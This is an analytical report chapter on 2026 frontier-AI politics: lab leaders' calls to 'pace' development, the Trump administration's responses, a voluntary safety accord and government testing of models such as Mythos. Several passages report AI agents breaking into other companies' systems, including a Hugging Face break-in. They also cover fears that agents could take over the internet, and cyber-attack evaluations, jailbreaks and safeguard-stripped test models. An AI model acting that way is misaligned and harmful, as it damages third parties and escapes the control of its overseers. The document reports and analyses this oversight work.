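On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of rival labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the next day that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose essay had annoyed David Sacks, later counted about 1,337 names.

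The statement said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, though they were worried about how the technology was advancing. In Pielke's terms, the request was closer to an honest broker's than most lobbying is, because it would have given the government another option without telling it to use that option.

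The number of signatories made the statement harder to dismiss by attacking one person's manner or donations, and rival companies were unlikely to agree on a rule that favoured only one of them. But all the signatories worked for labs, so an official who distrusted the whole industry had little reason to trust 1,200 of its employees. Nothing in Trump's September remarks suggested that the statement had influenced him.

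### "We trust Anthropic"

Anthropic's relations with the administration were improving by then. Tom Brown, the co-founder who had helped end the export controls on Fable, was now the company's most visible representative in Washington. On 1 September an Axios journalist asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered, and gave the reason: "They've done what we asked" (Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*). The next day Lutnick introduced Brown to G20 ministers, and Brown praised a post by Trump about the benefits of data centres.

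Lutnick was asked about the chief executive but answered about the company. Brown's friendlier manner may have helped, but Lutnick credited obedience. This fits the end of the Fable dispute, when officials lifted the controls after Anthropic had both changed its negotiators and built the filter.

### What each leader asked for

On or shortly before 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026)). On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay of about 3,800 words, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second,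 the Hugging Face break-in worried him, because a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

By "pacing", Amodei did not mean stopping. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

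1. Each leading lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

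Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thought an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them.

The other three answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) also quotes the posts by Altman and Musk.

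| Leader | Time on 12 September (US Eastern) | What he said | What he promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10 a.m. | Published the three-step plan | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Musk | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing in the post |
| Altman | 12:30 p.m. | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | Outside evaluators inside OpenAI |
| Hassabis | 7 p.m. | The direction was correct, but "the details need working through" | Nothing in the post |

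Altman also said in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027 because it had too much safety work to do. He later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had published its own policy calling for mandatory national safety requirements and international agreement on when development "should slow or stop". Altman therefore had his own position, while Musk and Hassabis only endorsed Amodei's.

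### Altman, Hassabis and Musk as messengers

Altman's requests to governments have changed over time. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw those licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By September 2026 his company wanted mandatory rules again. An official could conclude that he changes his position in response to new evidence or to suit whoever is in power.

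Altman's relationship with Trump changed even more. In 2016 he wrote a blog post comparing Trump's methods with Hitler's, which was at least as insulting as Amodei's "feudal warlord" remark. But in January 2025 he wrote that watching the president more carefully had changed his mind. That September, at the White House dinner that Amodei did not attend, Altman thanked Trump for being "pro-business" and "pro-innovation". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated to Trump's causes, and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's contract terms when Anthropic refused them. Altman's case suggests that an old insult need not ruin a lab leader's standing if he takes it back and his company cooperates.

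Hassabis has generally dealt with governments as a scientist. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting protein shapes. In March 2020 he attended a meeting of SAGE, Britain's pandemic advisory committee, in a personal capacity as a data scientist. In 2023 he suggested that governments set up a body like the IPCC to assess AI's risks. He has mostly avoided American party politics, although Google, which owns his lab, also gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. His post of 12 September was typical in supporting the general idea and leaving the details open.

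Musk had the closest and most turbulent ties to Trump. He spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, worked in the White House for several months, quarrelled with him publicly in 2025 and later made up. Berkowitz noted that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But in March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause for six months, and later that year he launched his own lab.

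### How officials answered

Trump replied on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", without explaining whom he meant, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He said America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN the same day that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate. He wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. Trump then insisted that he was not playing down the risk (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)). But he also wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026)).

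Sacks, who now co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied to Altman and Amodei together. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote. He told them that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

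In October 2025 Sacks had accused Anthropic, whose politics he disliked, of seeking regulatory capture. Now he also accused OpenAI, despite Altman's praise and Brockman's donation. This is fairly good evidence that the request itself prompted the charge, regardless of who was asking. Sacks did not extend his dare to Musk, an old friend and former PayPal colleague, or to Hassabis. That could be because of who they were, but they had also asked for less.

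The dare was a demand for a costly signal. A lab that slowed down alone would lose customers, which would give officials a reason to believe it was frightened. Sacks was right that a single lab needs nobody's permission to slow down, but Amodei had asked for an agreement among competitors, and competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei also argued that American labs could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or less careful Chinese projects would overtake them.

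Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most labs use, played down the danger. Trump could therefore take the side he preferred without opposing the whole industry. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump's allies called the four leaders' concerns overblown or self-serving.

### Why the four calls were not a clean test

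Officials gave all four leaders the same answer on the policy, despite Musk's money, Altman's praise and Hassabis's scientific reputation. The simplest explanation is that Trump did not want to slow down and would have refused anybody.

Officials never heard the four requests separately. The other three leaders endorsed Amodei's essay and referred to him by his first name, so the call for a slowdown reached Trump under Amodei's name. They also replied so quickly that Trump answered all four leaders at once the next day. If Altman or Musk had made the same proposal first, in private and without mentioning Amodei, officials might have considered it for longer.

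Their commercial positions differed too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed regulation but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader who persuades everyone to slow down may keep the lead. OpenAI was behind and would benefit if Anthropic slowed down, so a suspicious official could find a motive for either company. Altman's delay in selling shares looks like a sacrifice, but OpenAI might have wanted to wait for better results anyway. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November.

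### The campaign against Amodei

Trump's allies did single out Amodei personally. In the week of 21 September, a memo meant to make him the face of AI "doomerism" circulated in the White House. A political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser described effective altruism, the charity movement that Pete Hegseth had mocked in February, as a fringe group that had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", because some members worry about the suffering of shrimp.

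The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. Daniela Amodei's husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety work, and the memo called such ties "The Anthropic knot". The memo also listed causes likely to annoy conservatives, including abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly connect Amodei to any of them. Amodei has denied being a member of the movement, and his sister has said she doesn't identify with the term. Others also criticized the movement, including a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy".

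A second document, written for Trump to read, appeared just before Amodei was due to have dinner with him. Nobody has identified its source. *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported that the document accused Amodei of "a long record of attacking Trump" and "deep Democratic ties", and cited the Pentagon dispute as proof that he did not trust the president. It imitated Trump's posting style. One line said Amodei had claimed AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs as soon as this year, followed by "WRONG!"

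In 2025 Amodei had said this could happen within one to five years. The brief quoted only the earliest date, much as Patrick Michaels had shown Congress only the highest of James Hansen's three scenarios. A speaker who gives a range to be careful can still gain a reputation for exaggeration if opponents repeat only its most extreme end.

The brief's complaints were mostly about party and loyalty, but a senior official's remark to Axios was more directly about manner. The official said that when Anthropic staff had asked months earlier about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. By this one anonymous official's account, Amodei may have lost a private meeting with the president because of his personality. Curi and Caputo also reported a broader complaint in Trump's circle that Anthropic employed too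 many liberals and "strange Californians", so "weird" may have been partly a judgement about politics and culture.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slowdown, but no such memo about them is known. Amodei had written the plan, while the other three had only agreed with him, and he had fought the administration twice that year. Sources also told Axios that Trump's allies saw him as an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. The difference in treatment looks like a messenger effect, but these other factors may also explain it.

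### The UN address and the dinner

That September Amodei also addressed the UN Security Council, whose permanent members include China and Russia. The audience suited the third step of his plan, which depends on governments that do not trust each other. The speech probably did not help him with critics at home, one of whom had told Axios he embodied a "globalist approach to innovation".

Trump then overrode the advice that Amodei was too odd to meet. Altman and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had sat beside Trump at a state dinner the previous week, which Amodei missed because of a scheduling conflict. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei to have White House dinner with Trump* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Trump personally invited him to a private dinner instead. *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed that they met on Sunday 27 September.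 It was their first one-on-one meeting. Two days earlier an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and two weeks earlier Trump had rejected Amodei's main proposal.

Trump had already met Amodei at the G7 lunch in June and come away with a good opinion of him. His staff, who had assumed he would dislike Amodei, were therefore wrong, or at least too pessimistic. The invitation also suggests that a lab leader could disagree with Trump about policy and still meet him. Anthropic was about to go public and had some of the best models in the world, and one source told Curi that the White House was "trying to get everyone seated at the table".

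### The accord of 29 September

Two days after the dinner, Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. JD Vance, Scott Bessent and Johnson were there too. Afterwards Trump said that he and the executives had signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He had told government agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

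The accord mainly covered checking AI systems and keeping them under control. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether the systems behaved as their designers intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that they also agreed to try to prevent their tools from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". Zuckerberg told reporters that each company would develop "robust internal controls". Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name a new official to lead White House AI policy.

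The accord partly met the first step of Amodei's plan and did not adopt the second. Zuckerberg could sign it two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown because it did not require one. On the day he signed, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). Separately, the administration made some progress on the third step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, as part of a Chinese state visit that month. Amodei applauded the hotline.

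Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators who have employee-like access, as Amodei announced in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. But Anthropic had promised this access on 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord, so it would probably have granted it anyway. Altman had made the same promise that day. The best test of the accord would be whether companies that had promised nothing beforehand, such as Meta, now let outsiders examine their systems.

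### Why Trump signed

The dinner is the weakest explanation for the accord. By the morning of 27 September the White House had already planned the meeting with the executives, so Amodei could at most have affected its tone. The agreement also covered companies that had never quarrelled with Trump. Better relations do help explain why the White House included Amodei, whom it had left out of a similar dinner a year earlier.

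The rogue-agent incidents influenced the text more clearly. The promise to keep AI tools from accidentally hacking systems matches what had gone wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reported that their agents broke into other companies' systems. Officials could believe such incidents more easily than a forecast. No one had to trust Amodei's judgement to accept that the Hugging Face break-in had happened, because Hugging Face had detected it and reported it to the police before OpenAI made the connection.

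Public opinion gave Trump a reason to act before the midterm elections on 3 November. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. Many communities also opposed new data centres. At the same lunch, executives agreed to ease that opposition, for example by giving more money to local schools, so Trump also got something he wanted.

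Support from rival labs made an agreement easy to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered to admit outside evaluators, and a voluntary deal suited companies that feared a stricter law. Berkowitz reported that members of Congress were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

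The incidents and the election best explain why Trump signed anything, and his wish to stay ahead of China explains why what he signed was voluntary. The four leaders' call probably helped by making the subject hard to ignore for two weeks. But they had asked him to help slow AI down, and he agreed only to let the companies check their own work with outside help.

### The dispute over "free will"

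The united front did not last. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She cited remarks by Amodei over several years, including one that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. An old company slide made public in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

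Rivals had begun to distance themselves from Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman, who had agreed with Amodei in September, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had questioned the motives for the Fable controls, now worked for OpenAI and called the view "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, was also critical, saying God had given dominion over the Earth to humans, "not to robots, not to agents".

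Amodei rejected the report the same day, as Mills (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He opposed letting AI govern society but thought it could save lives by doing particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". His earlier remarks had been more balanced than the headline, since he had also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

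This argument came a week after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its rivals had an obvious interest in making the company look strange. It also gave officials a new reason for suspicion. They had objected in February to Anthropic wanting a say over how the military used its model, and by November they could also ask whether it wanted its models to have some control over everyone. The charge misrepresents Amodei's stated view, but it is simpler than the distinction he drew in reply, and opponents can quote his own words to support it.

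### The bills in Congress

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a system for pacing the most advanced models. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following these rules voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that OpenAI also wanted to pace development, so the companies still agreed on that.

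By 4 December members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is similar to the licence that Altman requested in 2023 and opposed in 2025.

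The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Trahan and Schiff are Democrats, so most of the support for the ideas in Amodei's essay has so far come from the party that Trump's allies accuse Amodei of favouring.

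Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It would then need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September, Trump said he would not police AI through legislation.

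## Government testers and the International AI Safety Report

In September, David Sacks told the lab leaders that he did not see what they saw in the lab. Britain and the United States had already tried to solve this problem. Late in 2023, each announced an institute to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, so that officials would not have to take a company's word. Both institutes are closer to Pielke's science arbiter than to his honest broker, because they answer factual questions about particular models. The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts write for governments, is closer to the honest broker. It reviews ways of reducing the risks of AI and leaves the choice of policy to its readers.

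### How the institutes get access to models

British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. This autumn, after Trump told agencies to drop the term "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

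Neither institute can force a lab to hand over a model. The American centre signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Labs often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a user could do after getting past them.

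Neither body recommends laws. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, the British institute advised organisations to install security updates promptly and control access to their systems, but it did not tell ministers whether to restrict the model. Howard Lutnick described the American centre similarly in May 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him saying that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and that "we're not going to regulate it".

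The American centre's mission also includes representing the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That task does not suit an arbiter, and a foreign minister reading one of the centre's reassuring test results would have some reason to wonder whether it was acting as a tester or as an advocate for American technology.

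### What the testers found about Mythos

Anthropic gave the British institute early access to Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release in April 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute's task was to measure the model's abilities, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

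The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

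The institute cautioned that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. The tests did not directly check Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

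Journalists could take the caveats as doubts about Anthropic. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, concluded that the jury was "still out" on whether the model was the threat Anthropic described, even though the institute had called it a "step up" over earlier models.

In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts in each test, the rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, but finishing "Cooling Tower" even once showed an ability that the earlier test had not found.

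Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partner companies had been using this newer version since 7 April. The institute's first results therefore described a weaker model than the one already in use. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anybody, and the mismatch made its warning look less justified. But a tester that gets its models from a lab depends on the lab to supply the right one.

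Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its review on 11 June. It assessed finding software flaws separately from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Anthropic's announcement had mentioned the two skills together. For exploit writing, Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because they were looking at the earlier version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

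Epoch AI found the evidence on finding flaws much harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, learned of only one new flaw from Mythos, and it was minor. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

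This answer was more useful than simply believing or disbelieving Anthropic. The security experts who wrote to Lutnick three days later said that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding or exploiting weaknesses. Epoch AI's review gives some support to their claim about finding weaknesses but contradicts their claim about exploiting them. The review was not wholly independent of Anthropic. Of the four tests that contributed most to Mythos's lead, one was Anthropic's own and another was the British institute's.

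### Whom officials cited

Bessent and Powell summoned the banks before the institute had published anything, though American officials may have had private briefings from government testers. Kevin Hassett did not credit a tester when he spoke to Fox News about the restriction on Mythos.

In the June dispute over Fable, officials acted on Amazon's report. The American centre's favourable opinion of the safeguards should have come from a neutral messenger, but it became public only through Anthropic, the least neutral one available. The centre's later findings on GPT-5.6 may have had more influence, but only in private.

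Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, relied on the tester much more openly. In a 26 June letter asking the White House to let the centre publish its work (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he cited its evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and called its staff a "trusted resource" for American AI developers. The findings he praised were also welcome to an American senator, since they showed security weaknesses in Chinese models.

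### Why the American centre stopped publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). MeriTalk cited a *Washington Post* report that the department had removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

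If the *Post* was right, officials rejected Burns because of a past employer, before he had reported any test results. His case is stronger evidence of distrust of the messenger than most of Amodei's quarrels with the government, because in those officials were also rejecting a request. They could reasonably have worried about a conflict of interest, but Burns's time at OpenAI does not seem to have bothered them.

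In June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's executive order on testing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized. The centre has since published at least one assessment, of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the *Journal* story. Fall resigned in July, and the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director.

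By November the centre still had no permanent director, and the White House had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

### The framework nobody outside can read

Trump's order of 2 June gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies. According to Budd's letter, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models were advanced enough to need them. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers. The order also gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for the voluntary previews of up to 30 days.

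The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished but would not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

Keeping the tests themselves secret makes obvious sense, because a lab could train its model on published questions and the answers might help attackers. But the framework's text is not classified, and officials gave no clear reason for withholding it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish whether they were protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or doing something else. The word "baffling" in the headline came from Chris McGuire of the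 Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the group's lead lawyer, who called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI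 Testing Framework*.

Despite the secrecy, the framework can still inform the officials who run it. Bessent can trust an NSA result more easily than a call from Amodei or Andy Jassy, because the NSA has no model to sell. But a lab that passes cannot use the result to reassure Congress or a foreign government, since neither knows what the lab had to do to pass. If a lab fails, it cannot show that officials treated it more harshly than a rival they liked.

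The arrangement is also open to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks made against Anthropic. Stan reported that developers of open-source models, which anyone can download, were largely left out of the preview (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right wanted the text published. OpenAI had asked for a "clear, credible" national framework with defined criteria and timelines (SiliconANGLE, *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private*, 2026). Publishing the rules while keeping the test questions secret would address most of these complaints.

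### Yoshua Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He has chaired the International AI Safety Report since governments asked for it at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. The report's first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

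The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the writers had "full discretion" over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). This is the main difference from the IPCC, whose member governments approve each line of the summary. Bengio's team can write more freely, but the governments that nominated panel members have not agreed to any particular sentence, so they can ignore the findings more easily.

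The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy noted, but Bengio has made many in his own name. In March 2023, he and Elon Musk both signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In 2024, he supported a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers. In 2025, he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer kinds of AI, and signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

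No prominent attack on the International AI Safety Report seems to have relied on Bengio's campaigning, although by the InterAcademy Council's reasoning about the IPCC's leaders, that campaigning should have damaged the report. His website announces the report among his own essays, so the two are easy to confuse.

The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. Bengio chaired both, and his public views were already well known when he took the job, but the American government had changed. Joe Biden's administration had helped prepare the first edition, which appeared nine days after Trump's inauguration. The second came out about a month after Trump ordered the country out of the IPCC and other international bodies, so the refusal fits a general policy better than an objection to Bengio. China backed the second edition, though its government has no obvious sympathy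 with his campaigns.

The report may also have escaped this kind of attack because little depends on it yet. Climate scientists faced their fiercest critics once governments were considering expensive limits on emissions, whereas no treaty or law is based on Bengio's report. If one were, opponents could quote years of his statements and argue that the report's choice of subject is a form of advocacy. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says the report focuses on identifying risks and evaluating ways to reduce them, although it acknowledges the potential benefits of AI. An official more worried about falling behind China would want a report on that.

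### Dependence on labs and ministers

Critics doubt that a government testing institute can stay neutral when labs lend it the models and ministers pay its staff. If the institute publishes results that embarrass a lab, the lab might send its next model late or provide a different version. Ministers can replace the institute's director, change its mission or withhold its findings.

The American centre is strong evidence for the second worry, since the administration did all three within about a year. Nixon abolished his science advisers in 1973 after some of them opposed him in public. The American centre, by contrast, had not opposed anybody, so being more neutral could hardly have protected its staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (June 2026) argued that weakened agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests were undermining trust in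 the administration's ability to oversee AI at all.

The evidence that labs punish testers is weaker. The British institute reported progress towards a broad jailbreak of Fable, which was unwelcome news for Anthropic. Defenders of voluntary access can also argue that labs need a believable tester, because officials discount what labs say about their own products. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Critics could reply that a company usually lobbies for an inspector it expects to get along with. The public record of 40 evaluations is too limited to show whether the critics are right.

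Some people also defend the White House's closer control, telling the Associated Press that it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps better funded. It could plausibly give the centre more influence inside the government, where an adviser close to the president has an advantage over a distant one. It would not reassure a legislator or foreign official who suspects that the White House has edited the findings.

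The British institute has not faced a comparable test, because no British government has yet wanted to silence it. The International AI Safety Report depends on the same ministers, since the British government commissioned it and the small staff that organizes its production works inside the institute.
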